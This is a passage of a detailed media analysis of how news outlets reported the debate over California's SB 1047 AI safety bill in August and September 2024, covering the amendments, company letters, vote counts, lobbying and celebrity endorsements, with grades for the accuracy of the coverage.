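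But the coalition's example of the weapons data is a good one, and Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, did not have a good answer to it. Writing for the group in *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the members of Congress that it was inaccurate to suggest the bill would slow open-source innovation, partly because anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for its safety. That rule helps the original developer only when the modification is expensive. Stripping out safeguards costs almost nothing, so the developer would have remained responsible.

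Brookings had a better reply, that the bill would discourage releases only to the extent that it demanded more than existing negligence law. It is hard to say how much more it demanded. A company that gives a model away may earn little from it directly, so it might keep the model private to avoid even a modest legal risk. Lofgren noted that Meta had recently withheld a model from Europe because of European rules. This shows that Meta would withhold a model over regulation, but not how it would have responded to this bill.

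The open-source developers' own letter was milder than the claims others made on their behalf. Writing to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI (a research group that trains open models), and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible AI and thanked his team for listening, but said the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming their community. In an industry letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, the signatories accepted that supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but said no amendment could fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

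### From Li's article to Pelosi's statement

Li's article appeared in Fortune on 6 August. The next day CalChamber, the state's largest business lobby, promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also sent her letter to Wiener on 7 August. By 9 August CalChamber (2024) was presenting Li and Lofgren together, under a headline about "tech experts" and a "leading" California Democrat.

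Lofgren sent her letter a day after Li's opinion article ran. Both predicted that a kill switch would scare off people who built on open models, and both complained that the bill ignored deepfakes and discrimination. Lofgren cited academic research and a July federal report that advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, but she did not cite Li. Her letter had four footnotes and was probably in draft before the article ran, so she probably did not get her argument from Li.

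Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August. He told her the bill was clear that developers no longer had to be able to shut down a model once it had left their possession, for example through open-sourcing. He had described the purpose correctly, but "clear" was too strong while the gap in the July wording remained. He also rejected her remark that the bill was moving quickly. On deepfakes and discrimination, he pointed to other bills among the about 30 on AI that the Legislature was still considering.

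On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to veto the bill. Parts of their letter repeated Lofgren's earlier one almost word for word. She had called the bill skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring" demonstrable ones, and the passage that Roll Call (2024) quoted from the group's letter contains the same words. The group also argued that the other AI bills Wiener had listed, more than 30 by its count, had a firmer basis in evidence than his.

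The group did cite Li, and so did Nancy Pelosi in a statement the next day. According to Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, both featured Li's article prominently, and Pelosi wrote that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Pelosi also mentioned the concerns of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Reporters most often quoted her judgment that the bill was "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful", lines that gave no reasons. OpenAI then wrote in its own letter against the bill that it shared Lofgren's concerns.

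Lofgren changed her argument after legislators amended the bill. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, and acknowledged that the amendments were substantial and had improved the bill. They no longer mentioned a kill switch, and argued instead that the bill would push companies towards closed development. They also argued that California could not keep out dangerous open models, because people would publish them in another state and Californians would download them. Gandhi answered that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. It would therefore have covered Meta, but not a developer that did no business in the state.

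### Old arguments reported as new opposition

Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) is a typical headline. An influential politician's opposition is news even if she has no new argument, and a former Speaker rarely attacks a state bill written by a member of her own party. Later statements against the bill cited earlier ones as authorities, but a reader who saw one such headline after another could easily have thought that a scientist, a House committee's senior Democrat and a former Speaker had each studied the bill and found the same fault.

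TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’* gave part of that background, reporting that Pelosi had pointed to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. On 26 August Fortune (2024) connected Pelosi and the other members to Li, writing that they "side with" her. But it said that the eight members had urged a veto "last week", when they had done so eleven days earlier, before the latest amendments.

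Two news outlets interpreted the House letter in opposite ways. The San Francisco Chronicle's report, which also ran in Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said the members' arguments "appear to echo" those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* cited the letter as evidence that "not all" of the criticism came from the technology industry.

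Both descriptions are accurate. The members were not industry executives, and they had their own reasons for opposing the bill, including a view that Congress should regulate AI. The Chronicle's description was more informative because it compared the letter with other opponents' arguments. KQED went further, writing that AI's proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help them kill the bill. If "rallied" means the industry recruited them, the claim needs evidence of contact, not just similar arguments.

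### Did a16z start it?

Dean Ball and the AI Alliance had both raised the open-source problem by May. By the June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was calling the duty a source of "constant consternation" in the open-source community. The interview that launched a16z's public campaign appeared the day after that hearing. These dates count against the argument, made by Lovely and others, that the claim about open source began with a16z and passed through Li to Congress.

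A16z may still have spread the claim, and two details suggest that its material was circulating. First, Li wrote that the bill would hurt "little tech", in quotation marks, a phrase the Chronicle identified with venture capitalists like Andreessen. Second, several opponents used the example of Meta withholding a model from Europe. Ramaswamy used it on 2 August, citing an article in The Verge. Lofgren used it five days later and cited the same article, and the group of eight repeated it on 15 August.

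Neither detail proves much. The Verge's article was less than three weeks old when Lofgren cited it, and anyone writing about open models that month might have found it. She and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff regularly talked to venture capitalists, but also to academics, civil society groups, open-source developers and federal agencies.

Ramaswamy's argument also differed from Li's and Lofgren's. His case about released models depended on the missing words "controlled by a developer", which neither of them mentioned. He did raise the threat of a shutdown ordered at the attorney general's request. That is close to their fear, but the July text did contain this remedy.

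Citations document the later links in the chain. The first link, from a16z to Li, consists of an investment and a borrowed slogan.

### What readers learned about Li's company

Li's article did not mention that she had founded an AI startup, World Labs, or that its investors included a16z, the firm leading the campaign against the bill. Fortune's author line described her only as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'" and omitted her post at Stanford. Li may not have told the editors about the investment, or they may have thought it irrelevant, but readers needed to know about it either way.

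Nine days later Fortune published a reply to Li by Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill. Fortune disclosed at the end that the office of Wiener, the bill's author, had helped to arrange the article. Neither piece disclosed that Li, who opposed the bill, had a connection to the bill's best-funded critic.

In The Nation on 15 August, the day of Bengio's reply, Lovely reported a16z's stake, so later reporters could have found it. The Chronicle's article that day named Andreessen as a source of the arguments against the bill and later mentioned Li as the co-founder of a Stanford AI lab, without connecting them. On 26 August Fortune called Li a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher. Just before that, it had mentioned a possible family motive for Pelosi, whose daughter Christine might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected the suggestion on KQED, saying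 her position "has nothing to do with elections".

The Financial Times explainer from September, which The Irish Times carried, listed Li and a16z side by side as critics. It did not mention the investment, although it did say that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised Musk's xAI. When Fortune (2024) reported the veto on 29 September and Newsom's choice of Li to help shape future rules, it finally mentioned World Labs and the $230 million the company had raised, but that sentence did not name the investors.

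Li presented her objections as those of a researcher who wanted better regulation, writing that she was not against governing AI and offering to work with Wiener on a different law. Her allies, like Pelosi, relied on her reputation, and CalChamber called her a "renowned computer scientist". She had spent the previous year urging President Biden to invest in public AI research, which is consistent with her article's worry about universities. The investment in her company by a16z does not show that she wrote for the firm's benefit, and her claims about the shutdown duty were weak whether or not she owned a company.

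### The replies from Bengio and Hinton

Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, answered Li on both the shutdown duty and liability. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, and that the drafters had designed this exception so that open-source developers could comply. Like Wiener, he treated this point as settled, although the July text still had a gap on it.

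He conceded more on liability than the bill's sponsors usually did. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it good in all circumstances. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, compliance "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise". His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. That harm was outside the bill's definition of critical harm, but the example shows why the bill's supporters cared so much about the stage before release. They had given up any duty to shut down other people's copies, so the only protection left was a careful decision about whether to publish.

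This is a better argument than claiming that the bill would leave open source alone. On this view, some companies might keep some models private, and should do so if a model is dangerous enough. Lofgren allowed that the risks might one day justify such a precaution, but thought the evidence so far was against it. Since the bill covered only models larger than any then in existence, evidence about existing models could not show which side was right.

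Bengio was less careful about small companies. He wrote that the $100 million threshold "ensures" that the bill would not hamper innovation among startups, but he overlooked those that depended on free models from bigger companies.

Geoffrey Hinton also supported the bill. Gandhi cited him and Bengio together as two of the most cited AI scientists, much as the bill's opponents cited Li. Reporters usually paired them too, and seldom gave Hinton's views on open models separately. Hinton had worked for Google, which opposed the bill. Both men had endorsed the bill in February and had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, the group behind one of the bill's sponsors. A reader could reasonably want to know that the supporters' experts had this history with the people who wrote the bill, although signing a statement, unlike a16z's stake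 in World Labs, brings nobody any money.

### Grading the coverage

Fortune gets grade 2 for Li's article because it printed her claim about the kill switch without a reply. It gets grade 3 for Li's article and Bengio's later one together. Opinion editors do not usually check a contributor's reading of a bill, but Li's was easy to check because the definition was three lines long.

Reason gets a grade of 2. It used Li's warning about academic research in its case against the bill, then cited a Berkeley professor who agreed. *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, from the German technology site heise online, reported her warning to readers abroad, saying that the kill switch and the liability rules could massively hinder AI development in the United States.

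Platformer stated in its own voice that large models would need a kill switch so that their developers could stop them in an emergency (grade 1). That is accurate but incomplete. In the next paragraphs, Platformer described fears for open source and the new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but did not mention that the kill switch requirement did not cover downloaded copies.

The Chronicle gets grade 3 for its coverage of liability. It reported the fear that big companies would stop releasing open models, explained the fine-tuning amendment, and quoted Wiener on his earlier changes for the open-source community. A news story could not have done much better, because nobody could check in advance how Meta would behave.

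The Financial Times did best among the news outlets. Its explainer, in The Irish Times, described the worry that developers would not build on open models if someone might turn them off "at a moment's notice", and reported that legislators had changed the bill in response (grade 4). In June the Financial Times had stated as fact that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety.

The explainer was still slightly wrong, because it implied that the exemption from the kill switch applied to open models that third parties had fine-tuned beyond a certain level. The final text exempted any copy outside the developer's control, including an unmodified one. The explainer also appeared on 19 September, more than six weeks after Li's article and three weeks after the Legislature finished voting.

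## August 2024: amendments and the reporting of California newsrooms

On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with Wiener's last large set of amendments. The amended text did not appear until 19 August, so reporters had to explain the changes from an announcement, and their headlines described them differently. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported for TechCrunch that the state was taking advice from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times presented the amendments as an attempt to "quell Silicon Valley fears". The New York Times used a neutral headline, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended*.

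### Weakening, concession or repair

The amendments weakened enforcement, since the attorney general could no longer win penalties for a violation that neither caused harm nor posed an imminent threat. TechCrunch's story was milder than its headline. In the passage that Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote* reproduced, TechCrunch wrote that lawmakers "bent slightly" to pressure. The final text was stricter in some places, requiring earlier audits and the publication of safety plans. Platformer and the Los Angeles Times, both writing before the new text came out, did not mention the stricter provisions.

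Two other headlines credited Anthropic: Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, which also called the bill a law. Wiener encouraged this reading by saying that he had accepted several "very reasonable" changes Anthropic wanted, though not all of them. The company had asked legislators to end enforcement before harm and to abolish the Frontier Model Division. But others also wanted a lighter bill, and startup founders had been complaining about its perjury provisions since June.

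Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, gave a different explanation in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. He said he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state faced a huge deficit. This is a plausible reason for dropping the Division, since a new state agency costs money. It doesn't explain removing the perjury clause or changing the legal standard, which would have saved the state very little. The deficit was also a more comfortable explanation for Wiener than pressure from lobbyists.

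Some of the amendments only fixed flaws in the bill. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning closed a gap that a16z's lawyer had correctly pointed out two weeks earlier. Platformer listed the change among "significant concessions" to the industry and described it as an answer to "widespread fears" about open-source models.

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* went furthest in portraying the bill as weakened. It quoted a critic, de Castro e Silva, who accused companies like Anthropic of "watering down" the rules and said that the bill now dealt with safety "only after damage has occurred". ITPro also argued in its own voice that legislators could only clean up a mess after somebody had made it (grade 1). That was wrong, because the final text still required testing and safeguards before release and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction before anyone got hurt.

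Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had the opposite complaint. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities or open-source developers.

### Three accounts of what had changed

TechCrunch, Platformer and the Los Angeles Times differed most on the attorney general's powers. TechCrunch reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a "catastrophic event" but could still seek an injunction, according to Best of AI's summary, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024). Platformer listed the same loss of power among the industry's gains, but did not connect it to the injunctions it had mentioned a few paragraphs earlier.

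The final text would have let the attorney general seek penalties for harm short of a catastrophe. For example, a developer could have faced penalties if it had neglected its safety duties and a thief had used its model to steal $5 million as a result.

The Los Angeles Times described the change accurately on 16 August, before the amended text was out, writing that the attorney general could pursue penalties "in the event of imminent threat or harm". TechCrunch's version spread further. Silicon Republic and KQED both used almost the same sentence about a catastrophic event, and KQED published its story at the end of August, when the amended bill was already public.

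TechCrunch gave the most complete account of the three of what would happen to the state agency. It reported that the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division but that a Board of Frontier Models would remain inside an existing agency. The other two reported only the Division's elimination, so their readers could have concluded that no specialist body was left.

Platformer covered the legal standard better than the Los Angeles Times. It explained that developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The Los Angeles Times wrote only that the standard had changed, although its headline included the words "Here's what changed". Both correctly reported that the perjury clause had been removed.

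Platformer also confused the two chambers. It first referred to the Assembly's appropriations committee, later called it the Senate's, and said the full Senate would vote next, when the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters

Anthropic wrote two letters about the bill, and reporters found both hard to summarise. In the first, on 23 July, the company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Markup wrote that Anthropic "came out in support of the bill if" it was amended, while KQED wrote that the company had "warned" that it could not support the bill without amendments. Both described the same condition but gave quite different impressions. TechCrunch, in the passage on Slashdot, listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents. On the day of the amendments, Anthropic had no settled position and told the Los Angeles Times that it would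 review the new language when it became available.

The second letter, from chief executive Dario Amodei to Newsom on 21 August, was more favorable. Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Tong (2024), in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*, quoted this for Reuters and added that Anthropic still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous". Her report, which didn't label the company a supporter or an opponent, was the best short account of the letter. Ghaffary wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill. That is also fair, since Anthropic had told Newsom the bill would probably do more good than harm and presumably didn't want him to veto it.

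The Associated Press reported in its story on the Assembly vote, published by ABC News as *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, that the bill was "supported by Anthropic" and that the company had called it crucial to preventing catastrophic misuse. Anthropic was more cautious in its letter, which IAPP quoted, writing that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden" given "the importance of averting catastrophic misuse". The company called averting misuse important but did not claim that only this bill could do so.

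The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* included both readings. It listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but said further down that the letter "did not endorse the bill". The Verge apparently chose to quote the letter without interpreting it. The copy of its report in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* has a note that editors added Amodei's words a day after publication.

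OpenAI's letter, dated the same day as Amodei's, was easier to report because it plainly opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. The Los Angeles Times quoted him at length, and Ghaffary summarized his argument in a sentence. Tong described OpenAI's position less precisely than Anthropic's. She wrote that OpenAI, Google and Meta had "expressed their concerns", which understates OpenAI's opposition.

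IAPP also printed Wiener's reply that OpenAI had argued for leaving the matter to Congress "instead of criticizing what the bill actually does". By that reasoning, he said, California would never have passed its data privacy law. The reply was effective but slightly unfair, since OpenAI had also written that it shared Representative Lofgren's concerns, which were about the bill's contents. Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave the state a "tired" argument, according to San Jose Inside's *CA Bill to Rein in AI Likely Headed to Newsom’s Desk*.

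### Stories that fell behind the bill

After the perjury clause was removed from the bill, the late August and early September reports by the Associated Press, Reuters, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times, KQED and IAPP either noted the change or did not mention criminal penalties.

On 28 August the Associated Press still reported that the amendments had "narrowed the responsibilities of a new AI regulatory agency", even though legislators had removed the proposed agency from the bill. The reporter may have meant the board that remained, but that board was inside an existing agency, so it was not a new regulator. The Associated Press also described covered models as needing "more than $100 million in data", although the threshold applied to the cost of computing. It did report that companies would have to publish their safety protocols, a late change that the mid-August stories had missed.

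Ars Technica was slower to report the August changes. The long extract from its coverage in Slashdot's *California Legislature Passes Controversial 'Kill Switch' AI Safety Bill* explains the kill switch and repeats Fei-Fei Li's objections but doesn't mention the amendments. One of them limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which addressed one of the main concerns about open source.

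On 11 September, Campus Technology wrote that the bill still awaited a final vote in the Senate, but the Senate had held that vote on 29 August.

### What a Sacramento reporter found out about whistleblowers

Three days before the amendments, The Markup published the CalMatters report that covered the bill's whistleblower protections in the most detail. It explained that existing California law was not enough because it mainly protected employees who reported a violation of state law. An engineer who thought a model could help someone build a weapon might have no violation to report, but SB 1047 would still have protected her.

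The report also traced the origin of the bill's protections. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had published a letter asking for stronger ones. Vox had reported that OpenAI required departing staff to agree not to criticise the company, or else forfeit stock options worth up to millions of dollars. The Assembly's privacy committee also recommended expanding the protections in June. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told CalMatters that she had helped add them because people in the industry felt muzzled. OpenAI responded that it had removed the non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues.

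Other newsrooms could have used the same documents. The June analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee recorded Wiener's promise to keep working on whistleblower protections, but the Associated Press did not mention the protections in its story on the Assembly vote. California newsrooms shared this failing with the national press. The Los Angeles Times left the protections out of both of its August reports, and KQED left them out of its story on Pelosi. Ghaffary and Tong gave them a sentence or less.

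The Markup's main source, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the bill was a step in the right direction but not enough. He and the other signatories wanted a way to report concerns anonymously to independent organisations with the expertise to judge them. The final text fell well short of this, requiring only an anonymous channel inside the company.

The Markup also explained, as the June and July stories about jail had not, that the founders' warning arose from a clause that made developers guilty of perjury if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing (grade 4). The story ran on 12 August, so the explanation was useful for about three days. It made one error, describing the bill as covering models that cost over $100 million "or" used a certain amount of computing power, when a new model had to meet both tests.

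### Lobbying at the Capitol

The Markup reported that Wiener had told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to abolishing the Frontier Model Division. Its readers could have predicted one of the main August amendments, and could also see that Wiener was negotiating with his critics in person while publicly attacking some of them.

Meta declined to make Kevin McKinley, its policy lead for California, available to CalMatters for the whistleblower report. But at around the same time, McKinley met the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times and told it that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The newspaper disclosed the meeting in its news story. The editorial board still came out in favour of the bill.

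In September KQED ran a story on its site about Governor Newsom's own ties to the industry. He had signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia in August and had started a pilot programme in February that used AI for tax advice. The reporter took these as signs that he might be reluctant to regulate. They are weak evidence, since a governor can buy a technology and regulate it too, but they gave readers information about Newsom that they could not get from a list of the bill's opponents.

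The most concrete fact about lobbying came from a national outlet, Bloomberg, where Ghaffary ended her story by reporting that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. She didn't report what they had spent or whom they had met.

### Seven versions of one vote

News outlets and Wiener's office published at least six different counts of the Assembly's vote on 28 August, and none matched the final record of 48 to 16. The main reason is that members could add their votes after the roll call. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists fourteen members who did so on SB 1047, seven for the bill and seven against. Without their votes, the count was 41 to 9, which Ghaffary and the Los Angeles Times reported.

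According to Micheli's *Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (2022), Assembly members may add a vote until the house adjourns that day, as long as nobody objects. Micheli's *Frequently Asked Questions about Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (2024) adds that they must have been absent for the original vote and that the late votes must not change the outcome. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who chaired the two Assembly committees that had reshaped SB 1047, were among the members who added late ayes on the bill, so a reporter who filed straight after the roll call would have missed both votes.

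The other counts came from Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), Ars Technica (as quoted on Slashdot), Campus Technology, KQED and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

| Count | Where it appeared | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 41–7 | Bloomberg Law | A mistake, or a count from before the roll closed |
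| 41–9 | Ghaffary; Los Angeles Times; photo caption in KQED | The vote as first announced |
| 45–11 | Ars Technica, on Slashdot | Six late votes included |
| 45–15 | Campus Technology | Ten late votes included |
| 41–16 | Text of KQED | The first count of ayes with the final count of noes |
| 49–15 | Senator Scott Wiener's office | The right total of 64, with one vote on the wrong side |
| 48–16 | Final record | All fourteen late votes included |

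Three of these counts (41–9, 45–11 and 45–15) could have been correct at some moment that day. KQED's 41–16 was probably never correct, because the ayes had already reached 45 when there were 11 noes. The figure from Wiener's office is harder to explain. A legislator may have changed sides late in the day, or a press aide may have put one vote in the wrong column.

This didn't change the outcome, but it did affect how reporters described it. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so the Associated Press had reason to write that SB 1047 had "squeaked by". By the end of the day, the bill had seven more votes than it needed. Campus Technology, using a count of 45 to 15, wrote that lawmakers had "overwhelmingly approved" it. Ars Technica called it "a strong possibility" that the Legislature would override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly means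 54 votes, nine more than Ars Technica had reported.

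## September 2024: letters from AI employees and celebrities, and the polls

After 29 August only Governor Newsom could stop SB 1047, and both sides spent the next month trying to persuade him. In mid-September he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). If he meant it, the callers' names were news, but readers also needed to know why the callers took their positions and how much they knew about the subject.

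### Two former employees and Elon Musk

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, made the first of the late endorsements in August. The Markup (2024) had just published Kokotajlo's account of an unapproved Microsoft test. The two men dated their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) 22 August, a day after OpenAI's own letter against the bill. They wrote that the company was racing to build AI "generally smarter than humans" and might along the way create systems that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

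One objection to the bill was that AI models had not yet caused any disasters. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* quoted the whistleblowers' reply that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". The reply is fair because the bill covered only models larger than any in existence.

Kokotajlo and Saunders shared the letter with Politico, according to TechCrunch. DailyAI and TechCrunch both put OpenAI's opposition in their headlines, so the story became a quarrel between the company and two former employees. The letter's most quotable lines contributed to this framing, since they were about Sam Altman, who had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. TechCrunch also printed OpenAI's reply, in which the company disputed the letter's account of its position and pointed to bills in Congress that it supported. The bill's sponsors posted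 a copy as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), but it is unclear whether they helped write it.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill in two sentences on 26 August. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but thought California "should probably pass" it. His reason was that governments regulate any product that might endanger the public, and he had favoured doing the same for AI for over 20 years. This argument supports AI regulation in general and doesn't depend on anything in SB 1047.

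Outlets treated Musk's hedges differently. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* kept "Tough call" in its headline. TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests* (2024) changed "should probably" to "urges", but printed the post underneath. The Washington Times (2024) began its quotation at "All things considered", which left out the first half of the sentence and most of the doubt. Fortune (2024) wrote that Musk had voiced his support "unexpectedly" and gave the wrong day.

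Quartz explained early on what the bill would require, which Musk had not done, but it repeated Fei-Fei Li's mistake of treating either the cost threshold or the computing threshold as enough for a model to be covered (grade 1).

Musk's support was less surprising to reporters who knew he had discussed the bill with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to Musk's xAI. Hendrycks wrote in TIME that Musk endorsed the bill days after their discussion, and The American Prospect repeated this on 28 August. It also noted that Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in July, so the endorsement was not a favour to the senator. Astral Codex Ten later explained that supporters were so pleased because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of nanny-state Democrats, a description that did not fit Musk.

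### Which employees turned against their bosses

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), labelled an exclusive, put the number at around 120. The San Francisco Standard ran a story the same day under a headline that began "Dozens of AI workers turn against bosses".

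Axios's report was plainer and quoted two sentences from the statement. In the first, the signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and make attacks on critical infrastructure easier. In the second, they said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. The second sentence deserved more attention than it got, because opponents had argued all summer that developers could not know what to test for, and people from the leading laboratories were now saying that they could. Axios also listed the bill's main opponents and mentioned that a group of academics, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, had called the bill a "solid step forward" the week before.

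The Standard had better numbers because its reporter counted the signers who worked for companies opposing the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* repeated the count: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They made up 37 of the 113 signers, about a third, so "dozens" was accurate. The other signers had left those companies, worked for firms such as Anthropic and xAI whose leaders leaned towards the bill, or signed anonymously.

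Tech.co blurred that distinction by opening with the claim that "more than one hundred AI workers" had gone up against their employers, although its own article gave the figure as 37. It also wrongly said the bill applied only to developers based in California, when it covered any company doing business there (grade 1). Digital Watch's *California’s AI bill gains industry support* exaggerated the industry's support, since companies and their trade associations were still mostly against the bill.

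Axios named three prominent signers: Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Tech.co added Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, along with Kokotajlo and Saunders. None of the six worked for a company that opposed the bill. Neither story named the 37 signers who did, and who had the most to lose.

Neither outlet said what share of staff had signed, though reporters should have given readers some sense of it. The fifteen signers at OpenAI were a small minority of its well over a thousand employees, and the three at Meta were a tiny one. These small shares don't show that everyone else disagreed, since employees had reasons to keep quiet. Tech.co mentioned one, OpenAI's earlier non-disparagement agreements with departing staff.

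The Standard's reporter was Garrison Lovely, who had attacked the industry's opposition to the bill in The Nation in August. He spent nearly three months reporting on the bill full-time, according to his *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*. He also wrote The American Prospect's story about polling and The Verge's two September stories about endorsements. A reader who followed the news through several outlets could easily have been reading one freelancer with a clear opinion on the bill. His count of 37 was still the most useful fact in any report on the employees' statement, and it narrowed the claim in his own headline.

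Hinton then shared the Standard's story on X and argued about it with Yann LeCun of Meta. VentureBeat covered the argument, so a statement about whether companies can test their models led to another story about two famous scientists disagreeing.

### The actors' union and two women's groups

On 10 September, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked its 160,000 members to support the bill. Lovely (2024), in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, wrote that the union had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its industry.

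He had broken the news of the union's letter to Newsom in The Verge on 11 September, along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women. Unlike most other outlets, The Verge let readers check the reporting by publishing all three letters.

The union described the bill's testing and safeguards correctly, but to show that it knew the dangers of AI, it cited two problems SB 1047 didn't address: sexual deepfakes of its members and the theft of their likenesses. NOW argued that the disasters experts feared "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women", and reminded Newsom how often women had voted for him. Fund Her warned of a race to build "independent thinking AI" and compared AI to social media, which lawmakers had tried to control only after it harmed children.

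Lovely reported these arguments and pointed out that the bill was not designed to address the groups' main concerns. He suggested that they saw "strategic value" in joining its supporters. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told him she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. This is good reporting on an endorsement because readers learn what the signers wanted and how far the bill would have achieved it.

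The Verge's article originally listed LeCun as a supporter of the bill, when he was among its best-known critics. The Verge corrected the error.

### The Hollywood letter

On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter to Newsom under the name Artists for Safe AI. They thanked him for signing two bills the previous week that protected performers against digital copies of themselves, then wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. They told him "We voted for you" and cited the AI employees' statement as evidence of the danger.

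Most headlines named celebrities. The Los Angeles Times named Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams, while Government Technology ran a version of the same article under a headline about celebrities in general. Deadline used photographs of Fonda, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal. NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reproduced a news report, and its title described only the political fight, not what the bill would do.

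The Los Angeles Times explained that developers would need safety measures, a safety plan and a way to shut their models down before it named seventeen of the letter's signers. It also reflected the August amendments, reporting that the attorney general could act only in cases of harm or imminent threat, and only on models that developers "directly control". It quoted the signers' claim that AI's grave threats were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", and gave the opponents' side. The Daily Dot also quoted the letter, along with Hamill's post on X, "The future is ours to protect!"

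AceShowbiz's *Hollywood A-Listers Urge Gavin Newsom to Regulate AI Hazards With SB 1047* wrongly said that celebrities were mobilising to regulate the use of AI "within the industry", a reading of the letter that the signers had tried to rule out.

It was reasonable to report the signers' names. Several had campaigned for Newsom against the 2021 recall, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, Lovely reported. A governor with national ambitions might care what his supporters thought, whether or not they understood AI.

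After the veto, Dean Ball wrote a critique of the celebrity support, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. He said that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union who "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI". Some of them, he said, dismissed the possibility entirely and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. He worried that people concerned about catastrophic risk would become another anti-technology movement.

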